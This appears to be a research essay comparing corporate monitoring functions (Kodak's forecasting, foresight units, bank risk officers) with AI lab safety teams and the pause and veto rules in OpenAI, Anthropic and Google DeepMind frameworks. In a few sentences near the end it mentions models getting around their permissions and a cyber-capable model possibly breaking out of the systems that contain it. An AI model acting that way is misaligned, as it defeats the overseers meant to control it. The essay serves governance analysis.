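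### Why Kodak declined anyway

The popular explanation is that managers were unwilling to damage the film business, and there is good evidence for it. According to Vinokurova and Kapoor's draft of June 2022, Sasson's supervisor asked the head of the camera division in the late 1970s whether Sasson should continue with the digital camera. The head replied, "Yes, and I hope you will fail." Stephen Waybright, an engineer at Kodak from 1983 to 1997, made a similar complaint in a comment on MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline*. He wrote that by 1993 his team could have extended its digital print service to people with home computers, but the strategy was to grow digital only where it would not reduce film sales.

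Vinokurova and Kapoor do not deny that managers felt this way, but they think it explains too little. They emphasise how long Kodak had to wait. Through the 1980s and most of the 1990s, its digital products lost money while film remained highly profitable, so each year the digital projects looked like a mistake. Some early digital cameras used ten AA batteries to take 70 pictures, and in 1996 a home printer could need ten minutes to print one large colour photograph. George Fisher, who became chief executive in 1993, said that Kodak had expected digital to come fast and had to find an interim strategy when it did not. A better monitor might have predicted these delays, but only a remarkable one could have predicted when the problems with batteries, memory, screens and printers would all be solved.

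Another explanation is that Kodak had no business to move to, or at least none that it liked. The company had always sold cheap cameras in order to sell film at a high margin, and digital cameras needed nothing comparable to film. In Vinokurova and Kapoor's draft, the head of Polaroid, the instant camera company, makes the same complaint about his own firm. Kodak's leaders kept judging digital projects against the profits on film, so nearly all of them looked like failures.

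Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's digital division from 1997 to 2003, wrote the article in MIT Sloan Management Review. He insists that senior managers were aware of the threat and constantly tracked how fast digital was replacing film. He blames the technology. Making colour film meant laying up to 24 chemical layers on a moving sheet in complete darkness, and only two competitors could do this well enough to challenge Kodak, whereas a good engineer could build a digital camera from parts that anyone could buy. Kodak's film plants were efficient only at enormous volume, so the cost per roll rose as sales fell. Shih has an obvious interest in an explanation that clears the managers, and he joined Kodak only in 1997, too late to have seen how it handled the warning of 1981.

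Luck also mattered. In 1988 Kodak bought Sterling Drug for $5.1 billion, hoping to use its knowledge of chemistry in medicines. The purchase set off mergers among other drug companies that left Kodak too small to compete in research, and Kodak soon got out of the business. Its Japanese rival, Fujifilm, spent a similar share of its sales on research, moved into drugs and cosmetics, and survived. This suggests that a film company could get through the change, but with only two companies to compare, it is hard to tell whether Fujifilm had better judgement or better luck.

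These explanations are compatible, and the evidence supports most of them to some degree. The claim that Kodak's leaders ignored digital photography has the least support. It is more plausible that they accepted the forecast but wanted a digital business as profitable as film, and kept choosing responses that left the film business intact.

Even if Barabba had been able to overrule everyone else at Kodak, that might not have saved the company. He could have cancelled the Photo CD, but he could not have made digital cameras profitable. He could also have taken Kodak out of film early, but by Shih's estimate that would have meant giving up billions of dollars in profits without other products to replace them.

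An AI lab is usually in an easier position than Kodak was, because it knows how to do what its safety team asks. Delaying a model may be very expensive, but it does not require the lab to invent a new industry, so Kodak's failure despite its efforts does not show that acting on a safety warning is futile. The compromise over film is more relevant. An executive can fully believe a warning and still choose the response that does least harm to the current product. At a lab, that might mean adding a few safeguards that fit the existing launch date. Sometimes those safeguards will be enough, but the lab has to test them to find out, however seriously the executive took the warning.

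Kodak also had roughly the connection between technology intelligence and strategic planning that third-generation advice recommends. Vinokurova and Kapoor's draft lists among its interviewees Tone Kelly, who was technical intelligence adviser in strategic planning from 1985 to 1998. We cannot tell from his title how much anyone listened to him, but his place in the planning department was not enough to rescue the company.

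### Strategist, initiator and opponent

*Corporate Foresight*, by Rohrbeck and Gemünden, gives the most useful breakdown of what taking part in planning can mean. "Foresight" here is somewhat broader than technology intelligence, since it also covers changes in customers, competitors and regulation. Rohrbeck and Gemünden studied 19 companies, including Volkswagen, Philips and Deutsche Telekom, through 107 interviews of one to two hours each. Earlier studies had relied on people who did the foresight work, who tend to think it matters, so Rohrbeck and Gemünden held 42 of their interviews with internal customers, the managers who were supposed to use the results.

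They found three roles. A strategist helps the company decide which new fields to enter and where to move its research money. An initiator supplies ideas for new projects by spotting customer needs, technologies or competitors' plans. An opponent questions existing projects, for example by pointing out that a rival has something better or that one of the project's assumptions is no longer true.

Volkswagen illustrates the first two roles, and the company acted on the resulting recommendation. Its sales in the United States were falling, so it sent 23 managers to live and work in the Los Angeles area for 18 months. They came from research, marketing, sales, after-sales service and financial control, and they stayed with customers' families for a few days at a time. They found that most of Volkswagen's models missed the parts of the market with the highest demand, and the company introduced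 three new models for those parts. These managers came from the departments that had to act on their findings, which is the main idea of the third generation. It probably also helped that introducing new models fit Volkswagen's existing business.

The opponent role is the closest match for an AI safety team. One company in the study had a unit of six full-time employees who followed outside developments and used what they learned to challenge research teams. They attended presentations of new projects, milestone meetings and review workshops, so they did not depend on somebody reading a report. Another company moved to smaller, four-cylinder engines after a foresight exercise, although an interviewee recalled that "everyone was saying we were crazy". Rohrbeck and Gemünden write that opponents can trigger the cancellation of projects, but do not say that opponents have the right to cancel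 one themselves.

Safety teams also play the other roles. They act as strategists when they help a lab decide in advance which capabilities would require stronger security, and as initiators when they invent a new way to monitor a model. It is easier to stay on friendly terms with the lab in these roles, because the lab gets something it can use.

Even the opponents in the study wanted the projects they criticised to succeed. Their main purpose was to make the company's products more advanced, and a research team that listened to them got a better product. A safety team may have to tell colleagues that their product is a problem because it works extremely well. The managers and internal customers who rated the workshops a success were judging criticism that served their own goals, so their approval may not extend to objections that serve people outside the company.

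The opponent role was also the least prominent. Rohrbeck and Gemünden counted the interview passages that mentioned each benefit of foresight. Their figures add up to 263 passages for the initiator, 217 for the strategist and 51 for the opponent. The opponent, the role that a safety team most resembles, therefore accounts for about a tenth of the total. The counts depend on what the interviewers asked and which companies they visited, and a single challenge might matter more than twenty suggestions. Still, people who used foresight talked much more about getting ideas than about having their plans questioned.

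Rohrbeck and Gemünden found that most companies that used foresight to start projects had a formal link to the innovation process, so somebody had to evaluate each idea, though the evaluators could still reject it. Two companies preferred to spread their findings through the intranet, mailing lists and a printed report, which reached more people but might miss the ones who ran research. The researchers could not say which approach worked better and recommended using both. Similarly, a safety team with a right to be heard before a launch would be sure of an evaluation but would still have to convince the evaluators.

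A finding can also go unread because middle managers withhold information to protect their own units. Rohrbeck and Gemünden cite a study of Kodak on this point. If that happened at Kodak, the chief executive may not have received later warnings, despite supporting Barabba's study.

### Memories and survivors

Much of this evidence comes from people looking back. The Kodak interviewees had spent an average of 24 years at the company, and some were describing meetings from decades earlier, so Vinokurova and Kapoor checked the interviewees' memories against documents. The story of Barabba's study has weaker support because it rests largely on his own account, published long afterwards, when everybody knew he had been right. A company of Kodak's size must have produced many forecasts, and people have little reason to retell the wrong ones. This makes it easy to overestimate how obvious the correct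 warning looked in 1981.

The choice of companies causes a different problem. Lichtenthaler studied leading multinationals, and Rohrbeck and Gemünden also chose large, established firms. A company that collapsed because it ignored its monitors would not have been available for an interview. The Kodak case has the opposite bias, since researchers study it because it failed. Rohrbeck and Gemünden's 42 interviews with internal customers were also unevenly spread, with 19 at Deutsche Telekom and none at three of the companies. Their study looked for ways foresight contributes to innovation, so it contains many more examples of useful findings than of neglected ones.

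The three generations may be too tidy. In the 1980s Kodak had a central research laboratory, business units with their own digital projects and an intelligence adviser in strategic planning, which puts it in all three at once. Consultants invented the scheme, and their clients would naturally want to reach the most advanced stage, so a history that ends with the method they were selling deserves some suspicion. Lichtenthaler's case studies make the connection between isolated monitors and neglected recommendations believable, but a well-run company might have had both joint planning and good results for some other reason. To tell whether joint planning improved results, researchers would have to compare many companies, including some that planned jointly and did badly.

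## Statistical studies: does a monitor's standing in the firm change results?

A few researchers have made comparisons of this kind. Those who study technology monitoring have looked at few companies, and have measured how well the monitoring was connected to the business rather than whether the monitors had any authority. Research on banks is more useful. Many large banks employ a chief risk officer, an executive who monitors how much the whole bank could lose. Publicly traded American banks publish enough about their executives for researchers to estimate how important the chief risk officer is.

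### Does looking ahead pay?

Early counts of companies that practised technology intelligence lack detail. Majidfar and colleagues describe the practice as rare and unsuccessful, citing Currill (1972), Balachandra (1980), Granstrand (1984) and Quinn (1985), but they give no figures and do not say what counted as a failure. A unit might have failed because its forecasts were wrong, because managers ignored good ones, or because the company closed it to save money.

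Technology intelligence staff have a practical reason to want better measures of their work, because a good evaluation offers them some protection when the company next cuts jobs (Loh and Mortara, 2016, *How to Measure Technology Intelligence?*). Comparing whole companies avoids the difficulty of judging a unit by single projects, but it mixes the effects of the unit's work with those of everything else the company does.

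Rohrbeck and Kum (2018) made such a comparison in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*. In autumn 2008 they surveyed European multinationals about foresight, which includes technology intelligence. Of the 467 firms invited, 83 gave complete and consistent answers. The questions covered how a firm noticed changes, worked out what they meant and tried out responses. A firm's overall score was that of its weakest step, so one that read every patent but never started an experimental project would score badly.

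Rohrbeck and Kum then compared each firm's score with how much foresight it needed, judging by how complex and changeable its market was. They called the 36% of firms with about the right amount "vigilant" and the 16% with more than they needed "neurotic". The other 48% had too little. Although the study focused on firms that practised foresight, 71% reached only the lower two of four levels.

Seven years later, Rohrbeck and Kum looked up the profits of 70 of these firms. Vigilant firms made up 63% of the most profitable fifth in their industries and 24% of the least profitable fifth. The vigilant firms' average profitability was 16%, compared with 12% overall and about 9 or 10% for the firms with too little or too much foresight. Among the 42 firms with a stock market listing, the vigilant ones grew in value by 75% on average, compared with 25% for the whole group.

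These percentages describe very few firms. Rohrbeck and Kum list ten vigilant firms that ended up in the most profitable group, which implies that the group had about 16 members, each accounting for six percentage points. They ran no formal significance tests and treated any difference above 15% as significant. They also measured growth in market value from 2008, when share prices were collapsing, so the firms that had fallen furthest had the most room to recover.

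### Well-run companies may simply do both

Foresight units may be associated with high profits only because good managers produce both. Similarly, houses with smoke alarms might have fewer serious fires partly because careful people buy alarms.

Rohrbeck and Kum checked for this. If good management explained both, the vigilant firms should already have been more profitable in 2008. Instead, the most profitable firms that year were less well prepared than the least profitable ones. Rohrbeck and Kum suspect that successful firms saw no need to prepare.

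This is decent evidence that the vigilant firms had not been better run all along, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. Suppose a new chief executive arrives at a struggling company in 2007. She sets up a foresight unit, but she also cuts costs, replaces weak managers and drops bad products. By 2015 the company has recovered, and the foresight unit gets all the credit. Struggling firms also tend to drift back towards the average. That could account for part of another finding, that 40% of vigilant firms moved up a profit group while only 9% of the others did. But a drift towards the average cannot easily explain why the vigilant firms finished ahead.

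Rohrbeck and Kum also looked for reasons behind individual companies' results. One aircraft maker did general market research but had no systematic way to use it in strategic decisions. It kept its old product lines and steadily lost market share. That sounds like the neglected reports of the 1970s, but Rohrbeck and Kum already knew the company had done badly when they looked for causes.

Their questionnaire covered whether foresight had links to strategy, research, marketing and financial control, and whether people in the company often challenged basic assumptions, but not whether the foresight staff could stop a project. The result therefore gives some support to the joint planning of the third generation, but it cannot show whether such authority would have added anything. The neurotic firms' market value fell by 6% on average, which is a mild warning against monitoring for its own sake,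 though there were only about 13 of these firms to begin with.

### Measuring a risk officer's rank

A chief risk officer's position is similar to that of a safety lead at an AI lab. Traders and executives earn bonuses from risky business that usually goes well, and the risk officer must restrain them. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) used annual filings from 1994 to 2009 to measure how strong that officer's position was at 72 large American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets.

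Ellul and Yerramilli combined six facts about each bank into an index. Four concern the risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether he or she was among the bank's five highest-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board's risk committee: whether any of its independent directors had worked in finance, and whether it met more often than the average committee. They set the weights using principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, based on how the six varied together, so they did not have to decide which mattered most.

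The pay comparison involves a lot of guesswork. Companies have to publish the pay of only their five top earners, and the risk officer was one of them in about a fifth of the observations. In the other cases where a bank had a risk officer, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed that the officer earned slightly less than the fifth-highest earner. They argue that this assumption makes an effect harder to find, because many of these officers will have earned much less.

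The main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days, or about 12 days a year. It averaged 4.7%. When the index was one standard deviation higher, tail risk the next year was 5.4% lower in comparisons between banks and 13.2% lower in comparisons of the same bank over time. For a typical bank, this would mean an average fall of 4.1% to 4.4% on those days instead of 4.7%, a useful but modest reduction.

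Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank's index for 2005 and 2006 with its results in the crisis of 2007 and 2008. An index one standard deviation higher predicted 10.6% lower tail risk. Banks with higher scores also had fewer bad loans and higher profits. The difference in return on assets was 89% of the sample average, but that percentage is probably so large because average profits were low in those years. Ellul and Yerramilli urge caution about these figures.

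Here too, careful banks may simply take fewer risks and also hire stronger risk officers. Ellul and Yerramilli found signs of this in the banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998, which had weaker risk functions over the following decade and did not strengthen them any more than other banks did. Ellul (2015) adds in *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* that the strength of the risk function seems to depend on how the whole bank is governed, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

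Following the same bank over time removes the effect of any permanent difference in culture, but a bank may also become more cautious one year and both strengthen its risk controls and take less risk. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened theirs between 1998 and 2000, since a rival's reforms should not directly affect a bank's own losses years later. The main results held. However, banks of similar size may have other things in common, and Ellul and Yerramilli think that stronger controls and a bank's general caution each explain part of the results.

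Two of their other results make it less clear that the benefit came from the officer's rank. When they split the index into the officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's oversight, neither had a significant effect on tail risk in the comparison that followed banks over time. The most obvious thing a powerful risk officer could have done was keep the bank out of the private mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but after allowing properly for bank size, they no longer found that banks with strong risk functions held fewer of these securities.

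### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid's *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012) studied the share returns of 372 American banks from July 2007 to December 2008. Whether the risk officer sat on the executive board made no detectable difference to returns. For 85 of the larger banks, the study also had data on whether the risk officer reported to the board of directors, the chief executive or neither. After allowing for size, capital and other differences, banks whose risk officer reported to the board had returns about 24 percentage points higher than other banks, and those whose officer reported to the chief executive had returns about 28 points lower.

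These effects are very large, given that the average bank in this group lost 26%. Aebi and colleagues attribute them to a conflict of interest. The chief executive wants growth and the risk officer wants limits, so an officer who reports to the chief executive has to persuade the person who may need restraining.

However, only seven officers reported to the board and six to the chief executive, so one or two unusual banks could account for much of either figure. A chief executive who is planning rapid growth might also prefer to have the risk officer report to him, so the plan to take risks could have led to the reporting line. Aebi and colleagues had no statistical method for ruling this out. All six officers who reported to the chief executive sat on the executive board, so they had high rank, and their banks still did worst.

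Reporting to the board helps only if the board wants to hear about risk. Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more independent directors, or more directors from finance, did no better in the crisis and in some comparisons did worse. They suggest that boards had been pushing banks to take risks that shareholders liked at the time. Banks with a risk committee also tended to have worse returns, although returns tended to be better where the committee met often.

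### When risk officers brought more risk

Sociologists have reached a much less favorable conclusion about risk officers. The United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to restrain corporate misconduct after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, and many banks responded by appointing chief risk officers. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) found that banks with such officers went on to hold more new and complex derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as whether a borrower defaults. The study covered the 157 largest banks from 1995 to 2010, according to the University of Toronto.

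One of the two reasons they give for this is what the officers wanted. UC Irvine's *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015), summarising a talk by Dobbin, explains that compliance staff usually exaggerate the danger of breaking the law because this makes them more important. But risk officers had learned to maximise risk-adjusted returns, the profit a bank makes for the risk it takes. Suppose the rules allow a bank 100 units of risk and its traders normally stop at 70 to be safe. An officer who wants to prevent losses will welcome the gap, but one who wants to maximise returns will see 30 unused units, which derivatives are a convenient way to use up. The American Sociological Association quotes Pernell saying that these officers thought such a margin for error "didn't serve shareholders".

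The other reason is moral licensing, the tendency of people to feel freer to act less responsibly after doing something responsible. Once the bank has a risk officer, other managers may become less careful. This could happen even if the officer is cautious, and it would be hard for the officer to notice.

The University of Toronto compares this to making a pyromaniac the fire warden. That seems unfair to the officers, who were doing what they had been trained to do and what shareholders wanted. It is also not quite capture, because the officers already shared their colleagues' aims when they arrived, rather than gradually adopting them.

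The finding has weaknesses too. It concerns derivatives holdings rather than losses, and banks also use derivatives to protect themselves. A bank that plans to expand its derivatives business has a good reason to appoint a risk officer first, and Ellul and Yerramilli did find stronger risk functions at banks that traded more derivatives. Other powerful groups may also have pushed banks toward derivatives. *The Rise of Risky Derivatives* (Dobbin, 2016), an earlier version of the work, points to their influence, and its subtitle mentions chief executives and fund managers.

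The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made a cleaner test possible. It required listed banks with at least $50 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer, and those with at least $10 billion to have a risk committee on the board. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 to compare banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied, and banks just above each threshold with banks just below it. Neither a committee nor a risk officer reduced risk, and one comparison found weak evidence that appointing an officer increased it.

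Risk fell after the law passed, but it also fell at banks that already had risk officers. Banks wrote about risk more, with the word appearing 170 times in the average annual report in 2005 and 322 times in 2015. The law changed much else at the same time, so a small effect of the officers could be hard to see. The result also applies best to banks near the thresholds, and Balasubramanyan and colleagues could usually tell from public documents only that a bank had a risk officer, not whether the officer was good at the job.

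### Reconciling the bank studies

The four studies conflict less than their headlines suggest, because they compared different things.

| Study | What differed between banks | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellul and Yerramilli | Strength of the whole risk function | Share price falls on the worst days | Smaller falls where it was strong |
| Aebi and colleagues | Whom the risk officer reported to | Share returns in the crisis | Better under the board, worse under the chief executive |
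| Pernell and colleagues | Whether the bank had appointed a risk officer | Holdings of new derivatives | Larger after an appointment |
| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | Whether the law forced the bank to add an officer or committee | Share price swings and worst falls | No clear change |

Having a risk officer did little good by itself in any of these studies. By 2008 every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had one, under a broad definition that included some chief credit officers and chief compliance officers. The differences between strong and weak banks in the crisis must therefore have come mostly from the officer's rank and pay and from how active the board was. In the simplest form of decoupling, a bank appoints an officer to satisfy a regulator and then ignores them, so the appointment would have no effect.

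That does not fully explain why some banks with risk officers took more risk. The most plausible answer is that authority makes officers more effective at whatever they want to do, whether that is limiting losses or taking as much risk as is permitted. This remains a guess, because none of the four studies measured what individual officers wanted, but it fits the evidence better than the idea that giving monitors more power is always good or always pointless.

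### What carries over to AI labs

The negative finding carries over best to AI labs. Outsiders learn very little from a lab's announcement of a head of safety. They would learn more from knowing whom that person reports to, how the job's pay compares with the head of product's, and how often the board discusses the safety team's findings.

A safety team could come to see its job as showing that each new model falls just below the safety framework's thresholds, much as the risk officers in the derivatives example took their banks up to the permitted limits. Engineers might also test their own work less carefully because they know a safety team will check it later. An outside tester could look for this by counting the obvious problems that reach the safety team before and after it grows.

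Labs may also have to wait a long time to benefit from a strong safety function. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with strong risk functions had better share returns during the crisis, but not in ordinary years. If labs are similar, executives could pay for the safety function for years without seeing a benefit, and researchers who studied only those years would not find one.

These estimates can't be applied to AI labs. Aebi and colleagues' thirteen banks were already too few to support a firm conclusion, and there are probably fewer frontier labs than that. Bank shares have bad days every year, so Ellul and Yerramilli could use ordinary share prices to estimate the risk of large losses, but the worst harms from AI have not happened. Researchers could count smaller incidents, such as models getting around their permissions, but nobody knows whether a lab with few small incidents is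 less likely to cause a catastrophe.

Share prices are also an incomplete measure of safety because they reflect only the owners' losses. When a bank fails, taxpayers and borrowers suffer too, but tail risk doesn't include their losses. Similarly, a safety function could protect a lab's owners very well, for instance by ensuring that the lab is never legally at fault, while doing little for anyone else.

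Finally, regulators inspect banks and decide how much capital they must hold, so a bank's risk officer who is losing an argument can warn that the regulator will object. A lab's safety lead usually has less outside support. Her rank inside the lab might therefore matter more than a risk officer's, since nobody else is likely to stop a dangerous project, but it might equally matter less, because colleagues can easily overrule someone without that support. The bank studies can't be used to tell which is true, because every bank in them had a regulator.

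## Published rules: who may stop a model at an AI lab

There are too few AI labs for comparisons like those between banks, but several labs publish their rules for deciding what to do with a dangerous model. These rules show who has formal authority, though not how much influence a safety team has in practice.

A safety team can hold three kinds of right over a decision. A right to advise lets it insist that the people in charge hear its opinion before they decide. A right to delay lets it hold a model back for a limited time without asking anyone. A veto lets it block the model for as long as it objects. The kind of right also affects how early a product manager consults the team. A manager who needs only the team's opinion can ask for it in the last week before launch, but one whose launch could slip by a month has a reason to talk to the team early.

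### OpenAI: advice that leadership can skip

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff run automated tests on a new model and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and judges whether the model has reached a threshold. If the group is unsure, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a study in a biology laboratory or an attempt by human experts to make the model behave dangerously.

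Staff also write a Safeguards Report, which sets out how the model could cause severe harm, which safeguards would prevent it, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and recommend better ones. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. The same person appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership chooses whether to reappoint them, so a member who wants a second term has some reason not to annoy the chief executive. Aebi and colleagues found that banks whose risk officers reported to the chief executive had the worst returns during the crisis, although there were only six such banks.

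Leadership can also decide without the group's participation. OpenAI adds this so that the group cannot "filibuster", presumably by delaying its answer until a launch becomes impossible. That worry is sensible, but OpenAI could address it with a deadline, such as giving the group ten days to respond before leadership may go ahead. Under the current rule, leadership may decide before hearing from the group, so the group does not even have a full right to advise. This could be a bigger weakness than the missing veto, because the group's knowledge gives it no real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, if the chief executive never asks for its advice.

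The group can do some things on its own authority. It approves OpenAI's descriptions of how each capability could lead to severe harm, and it makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework applies to a model. These powers cover detecting and interpreting, the first two of the five steps, so the group can largely determine what OpenAI counts as dangerous but cannot decide how the company responds.

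Under the framework, only the board of directors can overrule the chief executive, by reversing leadership's decisions. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports from leadership. If those reports are the committee's main source, it depends on the people it supervises to tell it about a disagreement. Employees can also find out by requesting a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information.

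In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Neither side disputes that senior staff inside existing teams were responsible for these subjects. Technology management researchers recommend a similar kind of integration, and TNW supports it with the same argument, that a central team can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them.

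TNW also writes that a named team used to decide whether a model had become critically dangerous. Under the framework, however, the Safety Advisory Group made that judgement, and the chief executive decided what to do about it. The Preparedness team had no veto, so the reorganisation did not remove one, though it may have changed how well OpenAI detects danger.

### Anthropic: an officer and a trust

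Anthropic's equivalent is its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which dates from September 2023. In the 2025 version, Anthropic promised to maintain the position of responsible scaling officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy. The chief executive and this officer together judged whether a model had reached a threshold and settled questions about deployment. The officer had a veto if both had to agree, but was only a very senior adviser if the chief executive could prevail in a dispute.

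Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. In 2023, Anthropic planned for the trustees, then five people, to elect a majority of its board within four years. In April 2026, the company expanded the Trust's role. The Trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the company's choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly (Anthropic, 2026).

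These powers over information help with the delivery step, which often failed in technology monitoring, but they do not let the Trust hold back a model. The Trust's main power is choosing directors, who can replace a chief executive, but that is far too slow to affect a launch only days away. Sceptics have doubted since 2023 that the Trust would restrain Anthropic in practice, though the new powers at least make it harder for the company to keep the Trust uninformed.

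| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Safety staff | Safety staff |
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Safety staff, in reports to the people who decide |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a person they designate | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer (2025 version) |
| Who can overrule them | The board | The board, through its ordinary power over management |
| Who else hears of the findings | A board committee, employees who ask, and the public in a shortened form | The Trust in regular briefings, and the public in Risk Reports |
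| Who can bring in outsiders | Safety Advisory Group, for expert opinions | The Trust, for reviews of Risk Reports |

### How a duty to pause became a freedom to pause

Anthropic's first policy made if-then commitments. If a model crossed a capability threshold, Anthropic had to have the corresponding safeguards in place. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a summary of the company's announcement of the third version, gives the example of a model with enough biological skill to help make weapons. When Anthropic introduced the policy in 2023, it said this meant it would have to temporarily pause training more powerful models if its models improved faster than it could meet its own safety requirements.

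Other labs made similar promises. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that three early policies set conditions for halting development as well as deployment.

Anthropic soon found it difficult to follow its rules exactly. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal, extended the interval to six months so that testers would not have to rush, and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. The report was unusually candid. It was also an early sign that a lab can respond to a gap between its conduct and its rules by changing the rules.

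By 2025 the policy covered the case where a model needed stronger safeguards before they were ready. Anthropic would then "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". A pause was one way to do this, though presumably not the only one, and Anthropic would decide what was acceptable.

Telling whether a model had crossed a threshold was harder. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed one of its thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. But it said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

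Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. According to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, a news summary, the new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends that the whole industry adopt. Anthropic explained that earlier versions had combined the two and that the thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than expected. The company added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals on which it grades itself, and Risk Reports, which estimate the danger from all its deployed models together.

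In April 2026, after readers had asked for clearer language, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, "even if not required by the RSP". It said this had already been true under version 3.0, which is surely right, since any company may stop work on its own product. But the added wording makes a pause a matter of choice, whereas the 2023 policy required Anthropic to pause under certain conditions.

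The change has a reasonable defence. A rule that takes effect at a threshold is only as firm as the test for that threshold. If the people who decide can always find grounds for placing a model just below the line, they have had discretion all along, and it is more honest to say so in the policy. Some safeguards may also make little sense for one lab alone, because pausing while rivals carry on delays that lab's model without necessarily delaying the danger.

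The main argument against the change is that it moves the burden of proof. Under an if-then rule, an executive who wants to continue has to argue, possibly in public, that the model is below the threshold. If the lab is merely free to pause, the safety lead who wants to stop has to make the case, usually with the same ambiguous evidence. The executive can then say, often correctly, that nothing has been proved. Ambiguous evidence that used to count at least somewhat in favour of caution may now count in favour of going ahead.

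Two months before the rewrite, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) had made a more general criticism. It found that some labs' commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and argued that outsiders need a log of changes and reasons to tell sensible adaptation from backsliding. Anthropic keeps such a log, and it published its reasons for version 3.0. It also publishes marked-up copies of its smaller revisions, including versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but its list of versions has none for 3.0, the biggest change. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, but readers who wanted to know exactly which promises had gone would have had to compare two long documents themselves.

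OpenAI's rules contain a different kind of exception. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions limit the change, but OpenAI's standard still depends on the least careful of its serious rivals. If two labs had the same clause, each could lower its requirements in response to the other, in small steps.

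### Before release, and before anyone at the lab uses it

A veto over releases would not stop a lab from using a dangerous model itself. Internal use of AI is already very large. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day of human work.

OpenAI applies its *Preparedness Framework* to every frontier model it plans to release, and to significant agents that only its own staff will use if they are a substantial advance on earlier systems. The required safeguards depend on the kind of danger. A model at the High level in biology needs safeguards against misuse before release. A model at the High level in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use, because it might be able to break out of the systems that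 contain it.

For a model at the High level in AI self-improvement, the only specific requirements are security controls. That is odd, because an AI that speeds up AI research does most of this work inside the lab. Security controls mainly make the model harder to steal or use without permission. They do not address the possibility that a lab's own researchers, with full permission, use the model to build its successor faster than anyone can check. OpenAI describes this danger in the framework but reserves the strict rule for the Critical level.

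At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough. This rule is the closest the framework comes to an automatic veto, because it applies without anyone having to argue for a halt. But someone still has to decide that the model is Critical, and OpenAI can end the halt by writing the missing standard. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached this level. On 7 August 2026, it said that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August.

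OpenAI had meanwhile said that it would slow down Astra's development, Axios reported, "as required by" the framework. The framework's rule says "halt", but it evidently leaves some room for interpretation. Slowing down fits the rule if Astra did not yet count as Critical, or if OpenAI had already specified the standard it needed. By the time of OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had concluded that the model was Critical.

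The clearest right to delay at OpenAI is a rule outside the framework that staff should pause an activity if they cannot dismiss a security alarm within 30 minutes. Doubt therefore leads to a pause, whereas if staff were merely free to pause, the activity would continue by default. OpenAI announced the rule in a company post and plans to extend the framework to cover such safeguards in both training and deployment. Until then, the rule is easier to change than one in the framework, where changes at least go through the Safety Advisory Group.

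Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, has moved in a similar direction. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, and the company updated the announcement in April 2026. Before launching a model that reaches one of the framework's thresholds, the lab reviews a detailed argument that the risks are manageable. The third version extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. This closes part of the gap that remains at OpenAI. But the reviewers work for Google, so the effect of a negative verdict depends on their standing in the company.

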